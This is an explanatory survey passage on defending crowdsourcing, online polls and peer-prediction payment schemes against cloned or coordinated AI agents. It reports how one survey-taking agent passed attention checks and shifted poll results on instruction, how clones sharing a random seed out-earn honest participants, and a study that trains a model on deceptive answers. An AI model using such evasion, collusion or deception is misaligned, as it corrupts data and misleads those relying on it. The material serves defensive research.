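*Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) combines the similarity of workers' answers with test questions. Its system, SADU, scores every pair of workers on the questions both answered, adding one for each match, subtracting one for each mismatch, and dividing by the number of shared questions. It then shrinks the score if the pair shares few questions, because one or two matches could easily be chance. With the recommended setting, it multiplies the score by 0.13 for one shared question and by 0.37 for three.

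SADU merges the most similar workers into groups, and stops when the similarity between the remaining groups is no higher than expected between a random guesser and a normal worker, plus a small margin. Good workers also end up grouped together because they tend to give the right answer. To tell good groups from bad ones, SADU checks each group's majority answer on about ten test questions and removes groups that get too many wrong. All the clones in a group fail together, so the operator no longer benefits from a few accounts that pass by luck.

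In the main simulation, 60 of 100 workers were Sybils. They did not look at the questions, and each gave the shared answer 90% of the time. The questions had four options, and a majority vote was right about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. After SADU removed the accounts it identified as Sybils, accuracy rose to between 70% and 100%, depending on how good the honest workers were. With two options, accuracy rose from 51% to 85%. SADU became less reliable when several attackers together controlled 80% of the accounts.

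Yuan and colleagues left out strategic Sybils, which adapt to the defence, partly because such attacks would take a lot of manual labour. This was reasonable in 2017, but AI agents can now do that labour.

Suppose an operator wants the finished software to misidentify one breed, which appears in 1% of the photographs. The clones label everything else correctly and agree on a wrong label for that breed. Ten random test questions would include the breed less than 10% of the time, and even then the clones would usually get nine right and pass easily. Copy detection is more likely to catch them, because they share a mistake on each of about 100 photographs. But if the operator's model tends to mislabel that breed anyway, the clones' shared mistakes would look the same as those of honest agents.

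A strategic operator can also identify test questions by comparing what its accounts receive. Suppose the company gives each worker ten of its 50 test questions and sends each ordinary photograph to only five workers. An operator with 100 accounts would see each test question about 20 times, so any photograph that reaches more than five of its accounts must be a test. To prevent this, the company would need at least 200 test questions for these accounts alone, and new ones for the next job.

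TDSSA, a 2020 framework for truth discovery against strategic Sybil attacks, addresses this shortage. According to the survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), it processes answers as they arrive and achieved high accuracy even under strategic attack. Any such framework still needs some trusted answers that the operator cannot identify in advance. If the clones recognise every test, they can pass them all, and the company's only evidence is that the clones agree with each other.

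### Clone-robust weighting

Copy detection and clustering require someone to decide how similar two accounts must be to count as copies. Language models make this difficult because they can produce text with any degree of similarity, from a light paraphrase to a loosely related argument. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) weights posts in a news feed so that near-duplicates share influence, which avoids setting a single cut-off.

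Their method needs a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two posts. The distance must be the same in both directions, and a detour through a third post can't be shorter than the direct route. For a given radius r, they link all posts within r of each other. Posts that are linked to each other and to exactly the same other posts form a group. In the simplest version, every group gets the same total weight, which its members divide equally. A post's final weight is the average of its weights over all radii from zero to a limit α, beyond which posts count as unrelated. The method works with any metric, whereas an earlier construction in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) covered only Euclidean space, where distance is measured along a straight line.

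Suppose a feed contains three unrelated posts and a campaign's 1,000 variants of a fourth. If every post has equal weight, the campaign gets more than 99% of the feed. Suppose also that all the variants lie within a distance ρ (rho) of the original, so no two are more than 2ρ apart. For any radius above 2ρ, the variants form one group out of four and get 25% of the weight. For smaller radii, they may count separately and get nearly all of it. If ρ is 5% of α, the campaign's average share is at most 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25%, or 32.5%, however many variants it adds.

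If the operator spreads the variants out so that ρ is 25% of α, the limit rises to 62.5%, and at 50% it disappears. Berriaud and colleagues describe spreading out disguised copies as the attacker's only way to escape the limit, since it requires "genuinely dissimilar messages". The defender can respond with a larger α, but then more independent posts also have to share their weight.

The general theorem limits the campaign's weight to what posts near the original had before the attack, plus 2|S|²ρ/α, where |S| is the number of posts before the attack and all radii count equally. With 30 posts, the second term exceeds 100% when ρ is more than 1/1,800 of α, so the theorem gives a guarantee only for almost exact copies. In simulations, the new weights did much better than the theorem guarantees. In one simulation, 20 variants joined a feed of 26 posts. Equal weights would have given the variants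 close to half of the feed. The new weights cut this to about the share of a few independent posts, but they also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users.

For dog labels, the distance between two workers could be the share of photographs on which they disagree. The clones are then 0 apart, Ann and Ben are 0.4 apart, and both are 0.7 from the clones. With α at 0.4, Ann and Ben each get a third of the weight, and the clones share the remaining third, however many there are. Ann and Ben again outvote the clones on photographs 7 to 10. However, ten independent, nearly perfect workers would also have to share one weight. Dong and colleagues' method mostly avoids this problem because it treats shared right answers as weak evidence of copying.

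Clones can make their labels less similar only by labeling some photographs differently, and they lose votes on those photographs. They can vary written explanations without losing any votes.

### Different wording, same source

Many agents submit a written rationale with their answer, and a system might use these texts to remove duplicates. Bara tested this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, using the invented company memos from the earlier experiments. The system converted each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clustered reports with similar embeddings. It then counted each cluster as one independent report.

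For 200 companies, the test separately varied whether the four reports on a company came from one memo or four different memos, and whether their rationales looked alike or different. A program added the rationales from templates after the agents had given their revenue estimates, so the wording could not affect the estimates.

A useful system would find about one cluster when all four reports came from one memo and about four when each came from a different memo. Going from one memo to four raised the average number of clusters by only 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero, while changing the wording raised it by 1.425. When all the reports came from one memo, different wording alone cut the coverage of the system's 95% intervals by 12.5 percentage points, because the system treated repeated readings of the memo as independent evidence.

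Bara then checked whether a different similarity threshold would help. A low threshold merges reports from different memos that have similar wording, and a high one separates reports from the same memo that have different wording. At every threshold, at least one of these two error rates was 0.846 or higher. Flipping a coin for each pair of reports would make both rates about 0.5.

Bara deliberately made wording conflict with source, so the test doesn't show how often the two conflict in practice. It covers only one kind of embedding and one clustering rule. But an operator who wants to disguise copies would create this conflict, and Bara's theorem on copies and independent reports shows that no method can resolve it perfectly from the reports alone.

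### AI agents in opinion surveys

Opinion surveys are harder to protect than labelling jobs because most of their questions have no right answer to check against. Researchers instead use attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree" on a particular line, which can catch people who click without reading.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that takes surveys on its own, using OpenAI's o4-mini, which is now far behind the best models. One part of the agent read each page and entered the answers, with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part chose the answers for an invented person with a set age, income, education, home state and party, and kept a record of earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them.

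Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each, with a new persona every time. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Westwood also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing Fortran code. The agent declined 97.7% of them. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It was less convincing on state capitals, scoring 74.8%, which is unrealistically high for ordinary respondents.

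One added instruction changed the results of a poll. Without it, 38.3% of the agent's personas preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. An instruction to favour Republicans raised this to 97.3%, and one to favour Democrats lowered it to 1%. The personas still reported about the same mix of party membership, so weighting the sample by party would not correct the result.

Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents. To submit fake responses, an operator would need accounts on the right survey panel and would have to be selected for the poll. Westwood considers panels with open enrolment the most exposed, while polls that recruit by random phone number or postal address are probably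 immune.

### What the platforms have done since

A year later, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such agents are. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that best separated the two groups. The most effective detection was based on typing, including speed, rhythm and pasting. Other tests used instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms.

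| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Some failures may come from people who pasted text or looked up answers, so the percentages are not exact counts of agents. The samples are also small, but the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is too large to be chance. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer significant after Zhang and colleagues removed those who had failed a test.

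The tests caught every commercial agent that worked alone, and all six agents that independent experts had built without seeing the survey. A seventh expert, who knew all the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that was never caught, although it did not try to get past one of the five, Google's reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent couldn't make money.

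That conclusion doesn't apply to operators who want influence. At $6.23 each, the 52 responses in Westwood's calculation would cost about $324, plus the expense of getting the accounts and learning which tests the pollster uses. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing their tests, for the same reason that labelling companies need fresh test questions.

Some platforms had already tightened their checks. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes the company's checks on phone numbers, locations and how respondents signed up. In one study, Prolific's authenticity check flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Two of the study's authors work for Prolific. One of them, Andrew Gordon,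 also co-wrote a reply to Westwood (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which argues that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up separate risks. Amazon's Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Controlling who enrols probably matters more than any test inside the survey. Zhang and colleagues checked how the platforms with low failure rates sign people up, and found procedures that seem to rule out large numbers of agents. But an operator can try to buy accounts that real people have already opened. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people traded Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Litman also traced many apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the survey fee.

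Checks on enrolment do little about real participants who ask a language model for their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That doesn't prove they all used AI, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their own tests may miss people who use it only for help. Participants who paste answers from the same model become honest copies, even if each is a real person with a single account.

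## Peer prediction: paying for agreement when the answer is unknown

Many questions have no trusted answer to check reports against. Nobody can look up whether a restaurant is noisy or a student's essay is well argued, and where a correct answer exists, finding it may cost as much as the whole job. If a company pays a flat fee per answer, participants earn the most by answering as many questions as possible without thinking. If it pays only for agreement with other participants, honest people with unusual experiences earn less. Someone who had a bad meal at a popular restaurant expects most other diners to have enjoyed theirs, so they earn more by claiming a good one.

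Peer prediction is meant to solve both problems. It pays participants according to how their reports relate to others' reports, without using the true answer. Since 2004, researchers have proved for several such payment rules that careful, honest reporting pays best. Their proofs assume that participants form their opinions separately and have no common plan, but neither assumption holds for clones.

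### Forecasting another participant's report

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the peer-prediction method in 2005. The organisers treat each participant's report as a forecast of what another, randomly chosen participant will report. They pay for the forecast using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their highest expected score when they state their true beliefs.

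Suppose 100 diners rate a restaurant's food as good or bad. The probabilities come from *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025). On average, two thirds of diners have a good meal. A diner who had a good meal thinks there is an 80% chance that another diner did too, while a diner who had a bad meal thinks the chance is 40%. The organisers know these figures, so they treat a rating of "good" as a forecast of 80% and "bad" as a forecast of 40%. Under the Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, each comparison with another diner pays as follows.

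| Report | Other diner reports good | Other diner reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Bad | 0.28 | 0.68 |

A diner who had a bad meal expects a payment of 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52 for saying so, and only 0.20 for claiming a good one. People who expect to be in the minority also earn more by being honest, because the payment depends on which forecast is more accurate, not on whether the two reports match.

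Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) explain in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that peer prediction makes truth-telling an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. But there are other equilibria. Honest diners earn 0.63 on average, but each would earn 0.92 if all 100 always said "good" without tasting the food. For yes-or-no questions, Kong and colleagues found a way to choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that, in most cases, truth-telling pays more than any other equilibrium. The organisers still have to know the probabilities in advance.

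A plan can pay without all 100 diners taking part. Members of a group that always says "good" lose money in comparisons with honest diners but gain in comparisons with each other. Han and colleagues calculated the group size at which the gains exceed the losses. In this example, no group of up to 27 diners can earn more by abandoning the truth, but a group of 28 earns more by always saying "good". Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one raises the limit by only one diner. If members insist on a plan that is profitable whatever meal they get, they need a group of 45. For clones, the relevant threshold is 28, because their operator collects all the payments and cares only about the total.

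Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, does not require organisers to know the probabilities. Participants give their own answer and also forecast how many others will give each answer. They earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than people forecast. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average forecast share)

where the average is a geometric mean, and participants receive a further score for accurate forecasts. Honesty pays because people treat their own experience as evidence. A diner who had a bad meal thinks that bad meals are more common than other people realise, and so expects "bad" to beat the forecasts.

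Truth-telling is the best-paid equilibrium here too, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that this requires the number of participants on each question to grow without limit. In an unlimited crowd, no single participant can change the share of each answer, but an operator with many clones can. Suppose 30% of 80 honest diners report a bad meal, and the average forecast is also 30%. Twenty clones join, forecast 30% and all say "bad". This raises the actual share to 44%, making "bad" surprisingly common, so it earns ln(0.44 / 0.30) = 0.38, while "good" earns ln(0.56 / 0.70) = −0.22. The gain disappears if the honest diners know about the clones and forecast 44%.

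### Comparing answers across questions

With a single question, organisers can't easily tell whether two participants agree because both looked carefully or because both always say yes. Dasgupta and Ghosh solved this by using several questions. The organisers pick one question that both participants answered, then pick one other answer from each participant, each to a different question. They pay 1 if the answers to the shared question match, and subtract 1 if the other two answers match. Participants who always say yes match both times and earn nothing.

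Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. The result covers questions with two possible answers and participants who are right more than half the time when they try. It also assumes that participants don't know whom the organisers will compare them with, "so there is no collusion". Hiding the comparisons stops two friends from making a private deal about one question, but it does nothing against clones that follow the same plan on every question, because they don't need to know which comparisons involve another clone.

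If there are more than two possible answers, checking for an exact match is too crude. Two graders who give an essay 4 and 5 points out of 5 have largely agreed. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, therefore count two answers as agreeing if honest participants give them to the same question more often than chance would predict. For answers i and j, they calculate

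Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

Δ is the probability that two honest participants give answers i and j to the same question, minus the probability that they do so on different questions. If Δ is positive, the two answers count as agreement. The rule, called correlated agreement, pays 1 for agreement on the same question and subtracts 1 for agreement on different questions. Organisers need to know only which pairs of answers have a positive Δ, and they can estimate this from the reports if there are enough questions.

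Shnayder and colleagues proved that no combination of strategies pays more than truth-telling, and that answering without looking pays strictly less. Two participants can expect to earn at most the sum of all the positive values of Δ.

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck developed a more general approach, which *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains simply. The organisers pay each participant for the mutual information between that participant's reports and another's. Lying, adding noise and ignoring what one saw all process the participant's own information, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot increase the payment.

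The early versions needed an unlimited number of questions for an exact guarantee. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) reduced this to twice the number of possible answers, so four questions are enough for yes-or-no answers. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities that two participants answer yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. If their answers are unrelated, ad − bc is zero, and it moves away from zero as the answers become more closely related. The organisers pay an estimate of (ad − bc)², which they can calculate without prior knowledge. Under mild conditions, honesty is then the best strategy whatever the other participants do, whereas the earlier guarantees depended on everyone else being honest.

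In these proofs, "whatever the other participants do" covers only strategies that turn a participant's own observation into a report, possibly with some private randomness. Kong also assumes that participants use the same rule on every question. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, which extends correlated agreement to a mixture of question types, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) write that the type of question and the participant's own observation are "the only information available to an agent". Clones have more information than that because they also share a plan.

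### What clones earn

Suppose a large pool of agents answers yes-or-no questions under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and the two answers are equally likely. Honest agents are right 80% of the time and err independently. Two of them give matching answers to the same question with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and to different questions with probability 0.5, so each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. Clones that always say yes earn 1 − 1 = 0 when paired with each other and an average of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 when paired with honest agents.

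Coordinated clones can do better. The operator gives them all the same secret number, called a seed, and the same hash function, a program that turns the seed and the text of a question into a yes or a no. The function always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random. The clones therefore agree on every question, while their answers to different questions match only half the time, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from each other. Their answers are unrelated to the truth, so they earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from honest agents.

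If clones make up a share x of the pool and the organisers compare agents at random, each clone earns 0.5x on average and each honest agent earns 0.18(1 − x). The clones earn more once x exceeds 0.18 / 0.68, or about 26%.

Under correlated agreement, any two participants should be able to earn at most 0.18 on these questions, yet the clones earn 0.5 from each other. The theorem is still correct, because it covers only reports based on a participant's own observation, and the clones' reports depend on a shared seed.

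The operator can also have one clone answer each question honestly and the others copy it. The clones still earn 0.5 from each other, and because their answer is right 80% of the time, they also earn 0.18 from honest agents. The table shows average earnings per comparison.

| Clones' share of the pool | Clone using a seed | Honest agent in that pool | Clone copying one honest look | Honest agent in that pool |
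|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Clones that copy an honest look out-earn honest agents at any share of the pool. The rule pays for duplication even when nobody lies.

An operator who wants money would usually prefer copying to using a seed. Copying earns each clone an extra 0.18(1 − x) per comparison, and the operator pays for only one look per question. If 100 clones make up 30% of the pool, copying earns them an extra 12.6 per question in total. The seed is more profitable only if a single look costs more than that, as it might for a question about a long video. So the company would usually receive one decent answer and pay for it 100 times. That is better than random answers, but an aggregator that counts the 100 reports as independent will still be far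 too confident.

Other peer-prediction rules have the same weakness. In the restaurant example, two clones that share one honest observation earn 0.84 from each other under Miller's rule, compared with 0.63 for two honest diners. Kong's rule favours clones even more. For two honest agents in the yes-or-no example, ad − bc is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, and its square is 0.0081. For two clones with a seed, ad − bc is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its square is 0.0625. Squaring increases the relative reward for near-perfect agreement, so clones out-earn honest agents once they exceed about 11% of the pool, instead of 26%.

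Honest copies also benefit, even without coordinating. Kohli measured an error correlation of 0.44 between models from the same family. If two honest agents with 80% accuracy had errors this correlated, they would agree on 82% of questions and earn 0.32 from each other, compared with 0.18 if their errors were independent. Participants could therefore raise their pay by switching to the most popular model, which would make the pool's errors more alike.

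Clones that agree on everything are easy to spot, but they can disguise themselves. If clones that answer from a shared seed each reverse 10% of their answers at random, two of them agree 82% of the time and still earn 0.32 from each other. Disguise reduces earnings more for clones that copy the answer from an honest look, because the reversals also make them less accurate. These disguised clones would need to make up about 17% of the pool to out-earn honest agents.

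*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer rule, enforced agreement, designed to work even if people care about something other than their average score, such as a bonus for passing a threshold. The rule fixes how many yes and no answers each participant may give and reverses some of the surplus at random, which removes the incentive to overuse the more common answer. But clones using a seed already say yes about half the time, so a limit of half yes and half no would barely affect them. The proof also assumes that the other participant in each comparison tells the truth.

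### The theorem on cheap signals

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no payment formula based on the reports alone can guarantee that it rewards only agreement that comes from examining the item. In the paper's model, participants can observe each item carefully, which takes effort, and can also observe a signal that takes no effort, such as an essay's length or a restaurant's decor.

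The theorem covers rules that use only the participants' reports and don't rely on knowing how likely each observation is. Under any such rule, truth-telling is not the best-paid equilibrium in some situations. If careful observation takes effort, there are also situations in which every participant would be better off if they all reported the low-effort signal.

To prove this, suppose participants' low-effort signals match each other as often, and in the same pattern, as their careful observations do. The reports then have the same statistics whether everyone reports the low-effort signal or the careful observation, so the rule pays the same amount on average. Participants are therefore better off when they all report the low-effort signal, because they save the effort of looking carefully.

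Gao and colleagues needed only one such situation to prove the theorem, so some rules may still work well in many others. Essay length would match the pattern of honest reports only by coincidence, but an operator can adjust a common random seed, another low-effort signal, until it does. If each clone reverses 20% of the answers that the seed produces, two clones agree 68% of the time, exactly as often as two honest agents. Their reports look like honest answers to some other set of questions. If half the pool is honest and the other half consists of such clones, no rule can identify from the reports alone which half looked.

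Gao and colleagues mention that participants could produce a shared signal by hashing an item's description. In Kong's simpler example, participants agree to answer with the first letter of each question. According to Kong, an earlier mechanism by Kong and Schoenebeck handles signals that take little effort to obtain by assuming that more sophisticated participants know what less sophisticated ones believe. This assumption is reasonable for essay length, since anyone who has read an essay also knows how long it is, but a careful reader would not know a signal that others generate from a secret seed.

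It isn't clear how often people coordinate in practice. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which participants reported honestly more often for a flat fee than under peer prediction. However, the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues cite another study that found no such problem, but that study offered many possible answers, which makes it harder to settle on one without talking. Clones can coordinate much more easily, because their operator can give them the plan. In 2026, researchers tested whether copies of a language model also coordinate without being given one.

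### Paying by spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend that organisers check a random sample of answers against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant's grades, instead of comparing participants with each other, and pay a flat fee for unchecked answers. For a checked answer, organisers pay 1 if it matches the trusted answer, and subtract 1 if another of the participant's answers matches the trusted answer to a different question.

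In the yes-or-no example, with trusted answers that are always right, an honest agent earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on each check, while an agent that uses a seed earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Looking and reporting honestly is therefore more profitable if 0.3 times the share of answers checked exceeds the cost of looking. If a look costs 0.03, the organisers have to check just over 10% of answers. This incentive doesn't depend on what other agents do, so agents gain nothing from a shared plan.

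Gao and colleagues proved that, for any of the existing rules their theorem covers, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make truth-telling the best-paid equilibrium. Suppose the organisers kept Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments for the unchecked answers. If everyone shared a seed, they would each earn 0.5 on those answers, whereas honest agents would earn 0.18. The organisers would then have to check at least 56% of answers before honesty paid more. Because peer payments also reward agents who share a seed, the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of looking.

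Spot checks remove the reward for coordination but still reward extra accounts. Let one unit be a dollar, so that a look costs 3 cents, and suppose the organisers check 20% of answers and pay 5 cents for each unchecked one. An honest agent earns an average of 10 cents per answer, or 7 cents after paying for the look. A clone using a seed earns 4 cents, which is less than an honest agent earns, however large the clone's share of the pool. But an operator with 100 such clones on a question still collects $4 for no work. If the clones instead copy one honest look, the operator collects $10 and spends 3 cents.

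Abolishing the flat fee would stop the payments for random answers, but each clone that copied an honest look would still earn 6 cents. Honest participants would also face more risk, since about one in ten of their checked answers would cost them a dollar. To remove the reward for copying, the organisers would have to limit how many reports each operator can submit, but spot checks don't show which operator submitted a report.

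Spot checks do have one advantage over the test questions used in labelling jobs. Organisers can choose which answers to check after the reports are in, so clones can't identify the checks beforehand.

Random checks are also expensive or impossible for some questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider them too wasteful for large crowdsourcing jobs. Kong notes that they can't work for questions without an accessible true answer, such as whether someone likes a restaurant. Organisers can check fewer answers if each check carries a larger reward. In the example, checking 1% of answers would be enough with ten times the reward. Gao and colleagues treat the rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for money. They report that a peer-grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years. A class also suits the method because teaching assistants can do the checking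 and the university knows who its students are.

### Hostile participants

Some operators want to corrupt the results and don't care what they earn. In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) studied how to keep honesty profitable for participants who try to maximise their own pay when a fraction α of the crowd colludes to cause disruption.

Their simplest rule pays each participant for the mutual information between their reports and those of a randomly chosen participant. With many participants and questions, it guarantees that an honest participant earns within about 4α of the most that anyone could earn, where α is the hostile share of participants. In the yes-or-no example, the mutual information between two honest agents' reports is 0.18 on their measure. Once the hostile share exceeds about 4.5%, the possible error of 4α is larger than the whole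 reward for honesty, so the guarantee is useless.

A second rule first estimates how honest reports relate to each other, using a statistical method that tolerates some corrupted data. Its error shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, but the proof holds only if at most one participant in 900 is hostile. That limit comes from the statistical method, so a better method would raise it. The guarantee covers only the payments to the other participants. Schoenebeck and colleagues leave detecting and punishing hostile participants to future work, so hostile clones might still be paid.

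These are worst-case guarantees, and particular situations can be less fragile. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) applies correlated agreement to participants who submit classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. It gives a condition under which honesty still pays even when some participants are hostile. With the numbers from the yes-or-no example, the condition holds if fewer than 37.5% are hostile.

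The worst attackers in this example know every true answer and always report the opposite. An honest agent agrees with them only 20% of the time, so it loses 0.3 per comparison with them, while it earns 0.18 per comparison with other honest agents. The losses cancel the gains when attackers make up 37.5% of the pool. Above that share, honest agents would earn more by reversing their own answers. If the attackers were right only 80% of the time before reversing their answers, they would have to make up half the pool to cancel the gains.

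Trusted ratings help against hostile participants too. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to select the good items from a large collection. Some workers rate reliably, but the manager doesn't know which, and the rest may do anything, including collude. The manager also rates a small number of items. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/(βε²), where β is the share of items that are good and ε is the share of bad items that the manager will tolerate in the selection. Adding clones doesn't increase the manager's work, but each worker has to rate more items as the share of reliable workers falls. The method limits the clones' influence but doesn't determine what to pay them.

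*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, October 2026) extended peer prediction to a case where someone manipulates the thing that participants measure. Carbon markets pay landowners for carbon stored in soil, and buyers rely on sensor readings. Most of the models that turn these readings into carbon estimates give higher figures for dry soil, so a landowner can earn more by drying the site first. All the reporters then honestly submit estimates that are too high.

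Peer payments can't reveal this, because adding the same amount to every report leaves every comparison unchanged. An operator who controlled all the reporters could therefore inflate every estimate without losing any payments. An operator who controlled only some would lose money in comparisons with honest reporters, but the loss per clone would shrink as the clones' share grew. The guarantee from Song and colleagues covers only reporters who don't collude.

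Song and colleagues detect drying by comparing models whose estimates it shifts by different amounts. If organisers know these amounts, they can estimate the carbon and the drying separately. In tests with eight models on 37,280 European soil samples, simulated drying led ordinary aggregators to overstate the carbon by up to 57%, while the new estimate stayed close to the true value. The method needs at least two models with different shifts. Eight copies of one model would all shift by the same amount, so organisers couldn't tell their reports from honest readings of richer soil.

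## Peer prediction tested on copies of a language model

The payment rules discussed so far compare short answers, such as yes or no. Agents usually answer in whole sentences, and two honest answers to the same question almost never match word for word. A language model can still compare them by estimating how likely one text is, given another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used such estimates to score long answers written by other models. In its main tests of deception, all the participants were copies of a single model, some honest and some not.

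### Sources, targets and experts

Each comparison has three roles. The source is the participant that earns the score, and the target is another participant that answered the same question. The expert is a separate language model, often a much smaller one, that predicts the target's answer twice, once with the source's answer in view and once without it. The source earns

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

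The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. Each participant serves as source for every target, and its scores are added up. The reasoning is that a participant who understands a question can often guess where others will go wrong, while a confused participant can't help anyone predict a well-informed answer.

The paper's worked example is a law question about when the "best evidence rule" does not apply. Ruth and Grace give sensible answers, while Eve's answer involves a professional mind reader. The table shows what each source earned on each target.

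| Source | Ruth as target | Grace as target | Eve as target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15.9 | 14.8 | 4.2 | 34.9 |
| Grace | 1.3 | 24.3 | 8.2 | 33.8 |
| Eve | −16.4 | −5.0 | 4.7 | −16.7 |

The main version of the algorithm also pairs each participant with itself, so the diagonal has entries. These entries roughly indicate what an exact copy would earn.

### What a twin earns

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of q without seeing the source's answer and p after seeing it. The source then earns log(p/q). Since p can't be more than 1, a source can earn at most log(1/q), which happens when the source's answer makes the expert certain of every word the target will write. An exact copy of the target can reach that limit. The expert also sees both participants' answers to three earlier questions, so it may notice that the two always match.

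Suppose a question has four equally likely options, and two honest participants choose the same option 70% of the time and otherwise spread evenly over the rest. Using natural logarithms, an honest source scores 0.45 on average and a twin scores log 4, or 1.39. The gap can be much wider for long answers, because any particular long text is very unlikely in advance. In one comparison from the law example, the expert gave the target's answer a log-probability of −309.0 before being shown the source's answer, so a twin could have scored up to 309 points.

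Among real experts, an answer scores far less than that when paired with its twin. Grace's answer scored only 24.3 when paired with itself, and Eve's own answer helped less in predicting Eve (4.7) than Grace's did (8.2). Even so, the self-pair made up 72% of Grace's total score.

Adding two copies of Grace would be enough to put Grace ahead of Ruth. In a variant of the algorithm that leaves out self-pairs, Ruth leads Grace by 19.0 to 9.5. If Grace's operator enters one exact copy, each Grace gets 24.3 from being paired with the other, and both tie with Ruth at 33.8. With a second copy, each Grace scores 58.1 and Ruth scores 48.6. The operator also collects three scores instead of one.

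Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. As with earlier peer-prediction rules, the proof covers participants who change their own answers but not participants who share an answer.

### Honest and deceptive instances of one model

The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. Qiu and colleagues turned them all into free-response questions and used the correct answers only to check the results. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size.

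In one experiment, the researchers used the scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model whose accuracy had fallen from 50.8% to 34.2% after the longest round of training on deceptive answers. They trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using scores from a 135-million-parameter expert. Accuracy rose to 43.2%, recovering a little over half of the loss. Training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge, a model that rates each answer directly, worked less well. However, the researchers had collected and scored the answers beforehand, so the model could not learn by trial and error to game the expert.

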